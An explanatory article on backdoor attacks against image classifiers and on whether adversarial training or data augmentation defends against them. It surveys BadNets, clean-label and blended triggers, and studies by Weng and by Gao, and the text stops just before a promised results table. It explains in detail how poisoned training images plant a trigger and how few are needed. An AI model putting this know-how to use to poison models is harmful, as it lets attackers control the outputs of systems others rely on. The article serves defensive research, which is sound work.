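# Adversarial training and data augmentation as defences against backdoor triggers, and when that training becomes unstable

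## Triggers, worst-case training and data augmentation

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it learns to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, called the backdoor trigger, appears in the input. The trigger can be a small square of pixels in the corner of a photograph, a pair of glasses on a face, or a rare phrase in a text. On inputs without the trigger, the model behaves much like one trained without tampering, so the usual check of measuring accuracy on held-out data doesn't reveal the backdoor.

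Some defences against backdoor triggers change the training itself, while many others look for the tampered data or try to repair the finished model. Developers alter their own training inputs, either at random (data augmentation) or in the most damaging way they can find (adversarial training), hoping that a model used to altered inputs will also ignore the attacker's alteration. Engineers developed both techniques for other purposes, augmentation to help models cope with new data and adversarial training to protect them from inputs subtly changed after training. Whether either works against a trigger depends a good deal on what the trigger looks like and which alterations the training includes.

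### Planting a trigger and using it

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, introduced the attack that later studies still use as a baseline. The attacker copies some training images, stamps the trigger on them, changes their labels to a target class and adds them to the training set. These are the poisoned examples, and their share of the training data is the poison rate. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, write the stamping step as

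x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

Here x is the original image as a list of numbers, t contains the trigger pattern, m is a mask that is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ means multiplication position by position. The trigger's values replace the image's values where the mask is 1, and the rest of the image stays the same.

CIFAR-10, the benchmark behind most of the experiments on this question, has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An attacker who wants the answer "bird" might pick a photograph of a truck, set m to 1 on the nine pixels in the bottom right corner, and fill those pixels with a black-and-white checkerboard. A grey pixel of road with the values (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) might become white, (1, 1, 1). The other 1,015 pixels stay the same. The attacker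 labels the picture "bird" and returns it to the training set, along with a few dozen pictures of other things, such as ships, frogs and horses, that have been given the same checkerboard and label. Training pushes the network to answer "bird" for all of them, and the only thing they share is the checkerboard, so the network learns to detect it. Once the model is in use, it answers "truck" for a new photograph of a truck unless the attacker adds the checkerboard, which changes the answer to "bird".

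The attack needs very few poisoned examples. When Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) reproduced it on CIFAR-10 in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, 75 poisoned images were enough, or 0.15% of the training set. Gu and colleagues had found filters in the first layer of their poisoned digit classifier that responded specifically to the trigger. They also poisoned a traffic-sign detector and tested it on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office, to which they had stuck a yellow Post-it note. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

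A sticker also lowers the accuracy of an unpoisoned detector, since it hides part of the sign. When images were marked with a yellow square, the unpoisoned detector's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. A detector poisoned with that square, using randomly chosen wrong labels, scored 1.3%, so the poisoning caused nearly all of the damage.

The truck labelled "bird" belongs to a dirty-label attack, in which the poisoned examples carry false labels. Anyone who looks at the picture can see that the label is wrong. Turner and colleagues showed that even a crude filter catches some of these examples. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set containing 100 poisoned examples. About 20 of the 100 were among the 300 images the classifier fitted worst.

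In a clean-label attack the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, so the attacker stamps the checkerboard only on real birds. Stamping alone hardly works, because the network can recognise the bird from its shape and so barely relies on the patch. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. Turner and colleagues therefore first made the birds hard to recognise, with small changes that a person would overlook, and then added the trigger. With 75 such images (1.5% of the target class), the success rate passed 50% for half the classes. During training, the network's error on these images was low with the trigger and stayed high without it, which showed that the network was relying on the patch.

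Triggers can also cover the whole picture. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a faint second image into the first:

x̃ = (1 − α)x + αt

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how visible the second image is. One of their patterns was a Hello Kitty cartoon, which has since become a standard test. They attacked face-recognition systems trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, and 115 blended examples could be enough for a success rate above 80%. The attacker can keep α small in the training data, where somebody might look, and raise it when using the backdoor.

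*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) calls the checkerboard a local trigger and the blended cartoon a global one. It also distinguishes two kinds of attacker access. In outsourced training, the attacker runs the whole training process, as a dishonest cloud provider could. In data poisoning, the attacker only slips examples into data that someone else trains on. Adversarial training and augmentation apply mainly to data poisoning, because the defender has to do the training. A user who downloads a backdoored model can only try to remove the backdoor.

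Studies of these defences report attack success rate and clean accuracy. Attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's target class, and clean accuracy is accuracy on untouched test inputs. Turner and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class when they calculate attack success rate. Without this exclusion, a perfect model would have a success rate of 10% on a balanced ten-class test set. Chen and colleagues count a prediction only if the model gives it a probability above 0.85. Neither measure means much alone. For example, a model that labels every input "truck" has an attack success rate of zero for the target "bird".

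### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example also makes a model give a wrong answer through a small change to the input, but it needs no tampering with the training data. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network trained on untampered data misclassify an image by adding a barely perceptible change, computed by maximising the network's error. *BadNets* makes the same distinction, describing adversarial inputs as bugs in a model that nobody has sabotaged.

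Adversarial perturbations and backdoor triggers overlap. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single faint patterns that make a network trained without tampering misclassify most natural images, which is close to what a trigger does. Someone looking for a universal perturbation has to use whatever pattern the network is already weak against, whereas someone planting a backdoor chooses the pattern first and trains the weakness in.

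Adversarial training is the main defence against adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The network f has weights θ, and the loss L measures how wrong its answer is for an image x with label y. The perturbation δ is the change to the image, and the perturbation set S contains the changes the training allows. E is the average over the data. The inner part searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change. Usually S contains every change that moves no single pixel value by more than a budget ε. For CIFAR-10, ε is commonly 8 on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files.

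Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Consider one colour value of 100 in one training image. With a budget of 8 it may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The procedure begins at a random point in that range, say 103, and does the same for the other 3,071 values. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each value whether raising it makes the error larger or smaller. Only the sign counts. If the sign is positive, the value goes up by a fixed step of 2, to 105, and after another gradient to 107. The next step would give 109, which is over the budget, so the procedure puts the value back to 108. This is the projection, which *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) defines in general as moving to the nearest point of the allowed set. In formula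 form, with α now the step size and Π the projection, each step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

After seven such steps, the defender feeds the altered image to the network with its original label and updates the weights as in ordinary training. The defender then starts a new search for the next batch. Each update requires seven gradients for the search and one for the weights, so it takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

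The weight update treats the worst perturbation as fixed even though it depends on the weights, so the update is not obviously valid. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, an optimisation result which implies that, for smooth functions, following the gradient taken at the worst point reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here because their networks are not smooth and their worst points are only approximate. In their experiments, the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily.

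The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step version. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced it as

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The one-step method changes the value of 100 directly to 108 or 92. This takes little compute and works well where the loss changes almost linearly within the budget. Training on one-step examples can also fail badly. With large budgets, Mądry and colleagues obtained networks that fitted these examples but had no resistance to PGD.

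The measure of success for adversarial training is robust accuracy, the accuracy on inputs that an attack has perturbed within a stated budget. Neither robust accuracy nor the budget involves a trigger. The CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD had 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step attack and 87.3% on unperturbed images, compared with 95.2% on unperturbed images for the same architecture with ordinary training.

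### Averages and worst cases

Data augmentation looks similar on paper. The defender crops, flips or adds noise to the images and trains on the results. *Learning Augmentation Distributions using Transformed Risk Minimization* (2021) describes this as averaging the loss over the distribution of random changes, and *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) uses the same quantity under the name of orbit-averaged loss. With g for a random change, the objective is

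min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_g [ L(f(gx), y) ]

so an average stands where adversarial training has a maximum. Suppose nine of ten possible changes leave the loss at 0.1 and one raises it to 3. The average is 0.39, and random sampling meets the bad change about one time in ten. A successful worst-case search meets it every time. Mixed forms exist as well: *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (2022) picks, from a set of ordinary transformations, the one that raises the loss most.

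Random augmentation can weaken a trigger by accident. When Turner and colleagues trained with random left-right flips and crops of two pixels, their clean-label attack with a patch in one corner became essentially ineffective. A crop of two pixels can remove most of a 3×3 patch, and a flip moves it to the other side. When they put the pattern in all four corners, so that no flip or crop could hide it, augmentation raised the attack success rate. They guess that the altered images made the task harder and the trigger more useful by comparison. Augmentation does not reliably stop even a single patch. Gao and colleagues also trained with random crops and flips, and their undefended network still gave the attacker's label on 100% of images with a 3×3 checkerboard.

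The same study compares random with worst-case changes. The researchers put a blended Hello Kitty trigger into 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, then trained one network with adversarial training at a budget of 4/255 and others with random noise of several strengths.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Adversarial, budget 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
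| Random noise, σ = 0.1 | 86.92% | 56.86% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.2 | 79.38% | 12.53% |

At nearly equal clean accuracy, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time after worst-case training and more than half the time after training with noise. The noise also changed the images much more. If its standard deviation σ refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, noise at σ = 0.1 moves an image by about 5.5 in Euclidean distance, while the adversarial changes were limited to 0.9. The direction of the change seems to matter more than its size, though this result covers only one trigger on one dataset.

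### How far a patch moves an image

A corner patch and a pixel budget allow very different changes to an image, and the limits are easy to calculate for a 32×32 colour image with values between 0 and 1.

| | 3×3 patch | Pixel budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Values it can alter | 27 of 3,072 | all 3,072 |
| Largest change to one value | 1 | 0.031 |
| Largest Euclidean distance | √27 ≈ 5.2 | 0.031 × √3,072 ≈ 1.7 |
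| Largest sum of all changes | 27 | about 96 |

The budget allows more total change across the image than the patch makes, but the patch concentrates its change in one corner. Changing a single value by more than 0.031 puts an image outside the set S, and an image with the full patch lies well outside it, as does almost any realistic version of it. On a mid-grey corner, a black-and-white checkerboard changes each value by about 0.5, for a distance of 2.6. Within the patch's 27 positions, the search can cover a distance of only 0.16, or 0.33 if the budget is doubled to 16/255. Adversarial training of this kind therefore never shows the network a clean image with anything like the trigger added.

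The min-max objective therefore gives no guarantee against the patch, because even a perfect solution would guarantee stable answers only for changes inside S. The defence may still work against triggers outside S. A blended trigger can change every value by up to α, so it is certain to fit a budget of 4/255 only if α is below about 0.016, whereas Chen and colleagues used 0.2 for a blended pair of glasses. Yet training at 4/255 almost completely removed the Hello Kitty trigger. Experiments are needed to determine whether stability extends beyond S, and in which directions.

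### Training on the attacker's examples

An adversarially trained network is trained to keep its prediction when someone perturbs the image. A trigger is a perturbation, so the network should also keep its prediction when a trigger appears. Gao and colleagues report this as the common belief they set out to test.

This belief does not account for where the training data come from. In the setting of Mądry and colleagues, the labels are correct and the attack comes after training. A defender against backdoors applies the same procedure to a training set that already contains the truck with the checkerboard, labelled "bird". For that image, the inner search looks for the small change that makes "bird" least likely, and the weight update then trains the network to predict "bird" anyway. The procedure makes every label in the training set more stable, including the false ones. Geiping, Fowl and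 colleagues (2021) point out in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* that after a breach there may be no way to know which data are clean, so the defender cannot simply exempt the poisoned images. The defender also has to choose S without knowing the trigger.

Gu and colleagues expected backdoors in models from untrusted trainers to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to detect particular features and treat them specially. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) sums up several later experiments by observing that models made robust against certain adversarial attacks may even become more vulnerable to backdoors.

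## Pixel-bounded adversarial training that made the backdoor stronger

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), Weng, Lee and Wu gave an early demonstration that adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor. They trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned data, one normally and the other with PGD, and then added the trigger to test images. On all three datasets, the trigger worked better on the network trained with PGD.

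The experiments used CIFAR-10, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the budget was 8 on a 0-to-255 scale, and each search took five steps of size 2. For MNIST, the budget was 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, and each search took ten steps of size 0.05.

They used a clean-label attack with a patch in the bottom right corner, 3×3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21×21 for ImageNet. Unlike Turner and colleagues, they did not make the images harder to recognise. They give the poison rate as 5% of the training set, which on CIFAR-10 means half of the target class. An ImageNet class holds only about 0.1% of the images, so one class cannot supply 5% of the dataset. They later explained that half of an ImageNet class amounts to 0.05% of the data.

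| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The attack almost always failed on the ordinary ImageNet network but succeeded about two times in three on the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy by 17 points on ImageNet and 11 on CIFAR-10, but this loss does not explain the higher success rates. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified 20.7% of clean images, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, only about 2% of images would be assigned to the target class by accident.

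### Weaker triggers and other forms of training

The researchers then tried several ways of making the attack harder to notice, one at a time. On CIFAR-10 the gap remained in every case.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success, ordinary training | Success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 patch | 47.1% | 99.9% |
| Single pixel | 31.1% | 69.8% |
| 3×3 patch, poison rate 2.5% of the whole set | 30.8% | 95.4% |
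| 3×3 patch, poison rate 1% of the whole set | 15.2% | 88.9% |
| 3×3 patch in a random corner | 31.4% | 95.1% |

At a poison rate of 1%, the attacker alters a tenth of the target class. This partly answers a reviewer of the paper who thought it was not very realistic for an attacker to control half of a class. The weaker attacks had less effect on ImageNet. With a 7×7-pixel patch, adversarial training raised the attack's success rate from 3.7% to 18.2%, so the trigger still failed on most images.

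Weng and colleagues also tried one-step FGSM training on CIFAR-10, which raised the backdoor's success rate from 64.1% to 83.7%, a smaller increase than with PGD. When they limited the Euclidean distance instead of the change per pixel, the success rate was 99.9%. Doubling the number of filters in each layer lowered the success rate to 52.6% after ordinary training, but it was still 99.8% after adversarial training.

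Certified training produced the same pattern. The method, interval bound propagation, passes a whole range of values for each pixel through the network, calculates limits on the possible outputs, and trains on the worst output within those limits, rather than searching for a bad perturbation. For some images, this provides a proof that no change within the budget can alter the network's answer. On MNIST, certified training raised the attack success rate from 36.3% to 92.4%. On CIFAR-10, the attack already succeeded 99.9% of the time against the ordinary network in this set-up, so the researchers reduced the poison rate to 0.5% of the whole training set. At that rate, certified training raised attack success from 81.8% to 100% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.7% to 50.8%.

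### Why robust training could favour the patch

Weng and colleagues explain the result with the distinction between robust and non-robust features, which comes from earlier research on adversarial examples. Non-robust features predict an image's class well, but a tiny change to the image can erase or even reverse them. Ordinary networks use them freely, while adversarial training pushes a network towards robust features, which survive such changes. A high-contrast patch that appears only on images of one class is a very robust feature.

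Suppose photographs of birds share a faint texture that raises certain pixel values by 0.02. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the search can lower those values until the shift is −0.011, which counts as evidence against "bird". A network that depends on the texture then has a high loss, so training reduces the weight it gives the texture. The checkerboard changes each value on mid-grey by about 0.5. The same budget can reduce that change only to 0.469, which leaves 94% of the pattern, so a network that detects the checkerboard keeps a low loss.

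The same thing is visible in the min-max objective. For a poisoned image, the inner part becomes

max over δ in S of L( f( (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t + δ ), y )

where y is the target class. Every image that the search can reach contains the patch t almost intact. The loss is low only if the network answers "bird" for all of them, including those in which the search has spoiled the bird's finer details. The bird's outline and the patch are the dependable clues that remain. Since the patch exceeds the budget, the search never produces a truck with the patch and the label "truck", and the network has no reason to stop the patch from deciding the answer.

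Adversarial training also performs part of the attack, because PGD makes the same kind of change to every image that Turner and colleagues made to their bird images before adding the trigger. PGD computes new changes at each update. Weng and colleagues note the resemblance, but add that Turner's changes stay fixed during training and do not make the network robust.

On MNIST the search can change each pixel more. With a budget of 0.3, it can darken a white pixel from 1 to 0.7 and brighten a black neighbour from 0 to 0.3, which leaves 40% of the contrast between them. A budget of 0.5 would let it turn both the same grey. Gao and colleagues later found that larger budgets can reverse the effect.

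### Evidence for and against this explanation

Weng and colleagues' direct evidence is a set of saliency maps, which use the gradient of the prediction to show how strongly each pixel affects it. For an ImageNet picture, with and without the patch, the adversarially trained network's maps were closer than the ordinary network's to the features a person would look at. In the reviews that NeurIPS published with their paper, *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), a reviewer objected that this account is "too weak and not systematically investigated" because it depends on a single example.

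The same reviewer asked whether other ways of making a network less sensitive to its input would also strengthen the backdoor. In response, the researchers ran a new experiment on CIFAR-10, training without PGD and penalising the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the image.

| Penalty strength | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 45.3% |
| 0.005 | 0.7% | 80.2% |
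| 0.01 | 2.5% | 88.9% |
| 0.035 | 13.2% | 99.3% |

This is better evidence than the maps. A network needs large weights to use a faint texture, and large weights produce large gradients, so the penalty should discourage the same features as PGD does. But more than half of the increase in attack success came with the weakest penalty, when robust accuracy was still below 1% and the network had no useful protection against adversarial examples.

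Other results also cast doubt on a simple trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. The researchers tested denoising layers, which filter the signals inside a network. On CIFAR-10, a network with these layers and ordinary training had no robust accuracy, yet the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time. On MNIST, the same layers combined with adversarial training gave 90.6% robust accuracy and an attack success rate of 20.8%. With these layers, adversarial training still raised the success rate on both datasets, but robust accuracy alone is a poor guide to how vulnerable a network is to the patch.

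The channel trigger seems to contradict this explanation. It sets the blue values in a small region to zero, and Weng and colleagues regard it as a non-robust, pixel-level feature, yet adversarial training raised its success rate from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.1% to 16.4% on ImageNet. Part of the difficulty may come from using "robust" in two senses. People may overlook missing blue, but removing it from a mid-grey region changes each blue value by 0.5, about sixteen times the perturbation budget. The result is therefore a problem for the claim that robust networks rely more on features that people notice, but it fits the narrower claim that they rely more on features the adversarial search cannot erase.

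The meta-review that accompanied NeurIPS's decision on the paper recommended this kind of narrower reading. It says that robust models rely on different features from other models and so pick up triggers more readily when the poisoned images keep their correct labels. It advised the researchers to build the paper around that claim instead of a general trade-off. Their reply to another reviewer supports the advice, since it reports that a dirty-label attack succeeded about equally often after ordinary and adversarial training. When a truck is labelled "bird", its real features don't predict the label, so even an ordinary network has to learn the patch. When the labels are correct, the network can use either the patch or the bird's own features, and adversarial training changes how much it relies on each.

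### Data filters and trigger reconstruction

Adversarial training also affected how well other defences worked. Weng and colleagues tested two of these, which try to remove poisoned images before the final training run. Both train a preliminary network and examine its activations on images of the target class. The spectral-signature method removes the images whose activations lie furthest from the average, and activation clustering splits the images into two groups and discards the suspicious one.

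With ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and a dirty-label patch on 5% of the whole set, 81.6% of the images that the spectral method removed were poisoned, compared with 100% for clustering. Both methods did much worse with adversarial training and the clean-label patch.

| Poison rate, share of whole set | Share of target class poisoned | Poisoned share of removed images, spectral | Poisoned share of removed images, clustering |
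|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 50.1% | 48.2% |
| 1% | 10% | 10.6% | 9.6% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

Removing images of the target class at random would give almost exactly these shares. At the 5% rate, the attack still succeeded more than 97% of the time after either filter. Clustering reduced the success rate on ImageNet from 65.4% to 11.9%, but it removed so many good images that the network recognised only 8% of the clean pictures in the target class, compared with 38% without the filter.

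A third defence, Neural Cleanse, worked better on the robust networks. It searches a finished model for a pattern that pushes inputs towards one class, then trains the model further on images with that pattern to remove the association. It has trouble reconstructing complicated triggers from ordinary networks. With a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, it left an attack success rate of 39.3% on the ordinary network and 1.2% on the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, the rates were 39.8% and 4.0%, and the pattern it recovered from the robust network looked more like the real watermark.

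All of these comparisons changed both the training and the type of attack, since the ordinary networks faced dirty-label attacks and the robust networks faced clean-label ones. The filters may have failed simply because a correctly labelled bird with a patch produces much the same activations as other birds. The results also do not separate the effect of robust training on trigger reconstruction from the effect of the labels. One reviewer objected to an earlier draft's claim that the attack "broke" the filters. The attacker had not adapted to the filters, which stopped working when the defender changed the training.

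### Whether the trade-off is necessary

Later theory supports the idea that scale decides which features adversarial training favours. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied a linear model that predicts a number Y as a weighted sum of features X with weights θ. Core features determine Y, and spurious features are merely correlated with the core ones. For a budget ε on each feature, the worst-case error has an exact form:

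max over δ of (Y − ⟨X + δ, θ⟩)² = ( |Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖₁ )²

Here ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training penalises large weights. A feature that varies by 10 units needs a weight of only 0.1 to change the prediction by 1, and the adversary can shift the prediction by at most 0.1ε through it. A feature that varies by 1 unit needs a weight of 1, which allows a shift of up to ε. Under this kind of budget, adversarial training increased reliance on spurious features only when their scale was larger than that of the core features. A patch that changes pixels by 0.5 meets that condition when the core features are faint textures. However, the model contains no backdoor, and its spurious features are ordinary correlations.

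Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, show that a network can be easy to backdoor without adversarial training. They analysed a single artificial neuron trained on a dirty-label attack and asked how strong the trigger must be when the attacker poisons a fraction π of one class. As π shrinks, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2) if the neuron's features are fixed in advance, but only as π^(−1/4) if they adapt to the data. An attacker who uses a hundredth as many poisoned examples therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong in the first case and about 3.2 times as strong in the second. In experiments with neural networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also found that weaker triggers were enough when the networks learned their features.

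*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* treats the conflict more abstractly, with backdoors that owners plant as watermarks to identify their models. Its main theorem states that every learning task allows at least one, and possibly several, of three things: such a watermark, a defence against adversarial inputs, or an attack that fools every model trained with comparable resources. The paper constructs tasks on which a watermark and a defence both exist, although the watermark is secure only against opponents with little computing power. Its defences may also reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them, so the theorem does not directly describe PGD training. The paper does show that protection against adversarial inputs does not always exclude backdoors or always require them.

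Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give conditions under which adversarial training helps against both. They assume that the perturbation set contains the attacker's trigger and that the poisoned examples are mislabelled. The inner search can then add the checkerboard to a clean truck, and the loss is low only if the network still outputs "truck". But the poisoned data contain trucks labelled "bird" with the same checkerboard. The network cannot fit both labels, so with enough data the defender either gets a model that the trigger does not affect or sees a high loss that reveals the tampering. In an MNIST trial, the worst-case training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples, and models with a low training loss also had a low worst-case loss on test data.

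The theorem applies only if the defender knows the set of possible triggers and minimises the worst-case loss, which may take too much computation. The contradiction disappears when the labels are correct, since a bird with a checkerboard is still a bird. However, a search that could add the checkerboard to trucks would train the network to keep classifying them as trucks.

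## Choosing perturbations that match the trigger

In most of Weng's experiments, the training adversary could only change each pixel value slightly. Gao and colleagues tested other kinds of change and a wider range of perturbation budgets, and found that adversarial training can then weaken a backdoor as well as strengthen it. Their 2022 preprint uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The 2023 journal version adds two more attacks and a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

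The preprint tests four attacks. Two are clean-label attacks, one with a 3×3 checkerboard patch and the other, Turner's attack, with a pattern in all four corners. The other two are the blended Hello Kitty attack and WaNet, whose trigger is a slight, smooth warping of the whole image. On CIFAR-10, the clean-label attacks altered 0.5% of the training set, and the other two altered 5%.

Gao and colleagues then trained networks on the poisoned data with four perturbation sets. The first limits the change to each pixel value, and the second limits the total change in Euclidean distance. The third, the perceptual set, limits how much the perturbation may change a network's internal activations, as a stand-in for what a person would notice. The fourth, the spatial set, lets the adversary move pixels around.

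### Moving pixels instead of recolouring them

Spatial adversarial training replaces the inner search with

max over w, with ‖w − γ‖∞ ≤ ε, of L( f(T(x, w)), y )

where T(x, w) is the image after its pixels have moved according to the map w, and γ is the map that leaves everything in place. The budget ε limits how far any parameter of w may differ from γ. Gao and colleagues used budgets from 0.025 to 0.1.

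For example, an affine map can shift, rotate, stretch and slant an image. If coordinates run from −1 at one edge of the image to 1 at the other, as in common image software, the map moves a point (a, b) to the horizontal position (1 + p)a + qb + r, where p, q and r can each be as large as 0.025. At the centre of a 32×32 image, only r matters, and the point moves horizontally by at most 0.4 pixels. Near a corner, all three terms contribute, and the point can move by about 1.1 pixels. The adversary can therefore move a patch furthest when it is in a corner.

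Shifting an image by half a pixel turns most of a fine checkerboard flat grey. Each new pixel falls between two old ones, so the software averages them, and the average of white (1) and black (0) is grey (0.5). The usual budget for changing pixel values is far too small to do the same.

After such a shift, a poisoned truck image is an ordinary truck image mislabelled "bird". Thousands of other trucks are labelled "truck", so the network can fit the poisoned one only by memorising it, and it learns no general rule about checkerboards. The search only has to destroy the trigger on poisoned images, which is a weaker requirement than in Manoj and Blum's theorem, where it had to be able to add the trigger to clean images.

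The shapes in the Hello Kitty cartoon, by contrast, are many pixels wide, so a shift of half a pixel hardly affects them, but the cartoon is blended in only faintly. At a blending strength of 0.1, a value that differs by 0.3 between the photograph and the cartoon changes by only 0.03, which a perturbation budget of 8/255 (0.031) can cancel completely.

Gao and colleagues conjecture that the patch is distorted, and support this with pictures of the transformed images. *SFIBA* (2025) gives some indirect support. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of how very wide networks learn, to argue that an invisible trigger loses its effect if it is shifted when the model is in use. But this argument is about a network that has already been trained, and training on shifted images could in principle teach a network to recognise the trigger in several positions.

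### Results by trigger and budget

The outcomes on CIFAR-10 fit this account fairly well.

| Trigger | Training with a pixel budget | Spatial training |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch, clean-label | Attack grows stronger up to 12/255; near 0% success at 16/255, with clean accuracy near 70% | Near 0% success at 0.025, with clean accuracy near 85% |
| Blended Hello Kitty | Near 0% success at 4/255 | Fails even at 0.1 |
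| Faint sinusoidal wave | Near 0% success at 12/255, with clean accuracy near 78% | Fails |
| WaNet | Works | Works |

With a pixel budget of 12/255, the patch attack still succeeded every time, although clean accuracy had already dropped to about 80%. Gao and colleagues call Weng's finding incomplete because a larger budget reverses it. The reversal has little practical value, since the larger budget lowers clean accuracy by about 25 points. It is also hard to explain it by saying that the perturbations erase the trigger, because even a change of 16/255 is far too small to hide a black-and-white pattern. Perhaps a network that fits the whole dataset badly also fits the 250 poisoned images badly, but the experiment does not test this.

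Perceptual training removed the blended trigger and WaNet but failed against the patches. WaNet was weak against every kind of adversarial training, even though its designers made it hard to see. Gao and colleagues take this as a warning that inconspicuous triggers may not be durable.

The journal version tests more variations of the attacks. Against clean-label patches, spatial budgets of 0.025 or 0.05 were enough at the poison rates tested. Dirty-label patches needed 0.075, and even that failed when 10% of the training set was poisoned. On CIFAR-10, that rate means 5,000 poisoned images, so the training set contains about as many images mislabelled as birds as real bird images. Gao and colleagues argue that an attacker could hardly control so much data. For patches from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels, a spatial budget of 0.05 greatly reduced the attack's success rate. For the cartoon trigger, a pixel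 budget of 8/255 nearly removed the backdoor at blending strengths up to 0.15 and weakened it at 0.2.

### Worst-case against random movement

Random movement would take much less computation than the adversarial search. Gao and colleagues compared the two as defences against the 3×3 patch, with σ setting the strength of the random movement.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
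| No defence | 94.82% | 100.00% |
| Spatial adversarial, budget 0.025 | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Random movement, σ = 0.05 | 89.73% | 77.17% |
| Random movement, σ = 0.1 | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Random movement, σ = 0.15 | 80.49% | 9.89% |
| Random movement, σ = 0.2 | 63.92% | 14.23% |

At about 84% clean accuracy, the attack succeeded 3% of the time after training with worst-case movement and 45% of the time with random movement. Random movement can bring the success rate below 10% if accuracy falls by another three points, a trade-off that a developer with little computing power might accept. Beyond that, stronger movement lowers accuracy and raises the attack's success rate.

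The journal version repeats the comparison for the blended trigger with a different kind of noise, which randomly raises or lowers each pixel value by the full budget. Noise of 16/255 gave about the same clean accuracy (87%) as adversarial training at 4/255, but the attack still succeeded 30.96% of the time, compared with less than 5% after adversarial training. In Gao and colleagues' tests, dirty-label patches also kept working when training used augmentations that mix two images.

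### Relaxed and composite training

Random noise can still be useful in small amounts. Gao and colleagues mix it with the adversarial change to win back some clean accuracy:

x′ = x + βu + (1 − β)v

u is the perturbation that the search finds, v is random noise of the same size, and β sets the balance between them. Suppose the search raises a pixel value by the full budget of 8. The noise is +8 or −8 with equal chance. With β = 0.9 the total change is 8 or 6.4, which keeps nearly all of the adversarial change. With β = 0.6 it is 8 or 1.6, so half of the values barely move. In the experiments, β = 0.9 raised clean accuracy by one or two points and hardly affected the attack success rate. Lowering β to 0.6 made the defence ineffective in most cases.

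Composite adversarial training is designed for a defender who does not know whether the trigger is a patch or a faint overlay. For each batch, it searches for the most damaging movement of the pixels, then for the most damaging change in pixel values on the moved image, and updates the network on the result. The preprint limits movement to 0.025 and changes in pixel values to 2/255. The journal version doubles both limits and relaxes each perturbation with β = 0.8.

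For these tests Gao and colleagues switched the patch attacks to dirty labels, except for Turner's, and raised the poison rate for patches on CIFAR-10 to 1% of the training set. The preprint reports these attack success rates:

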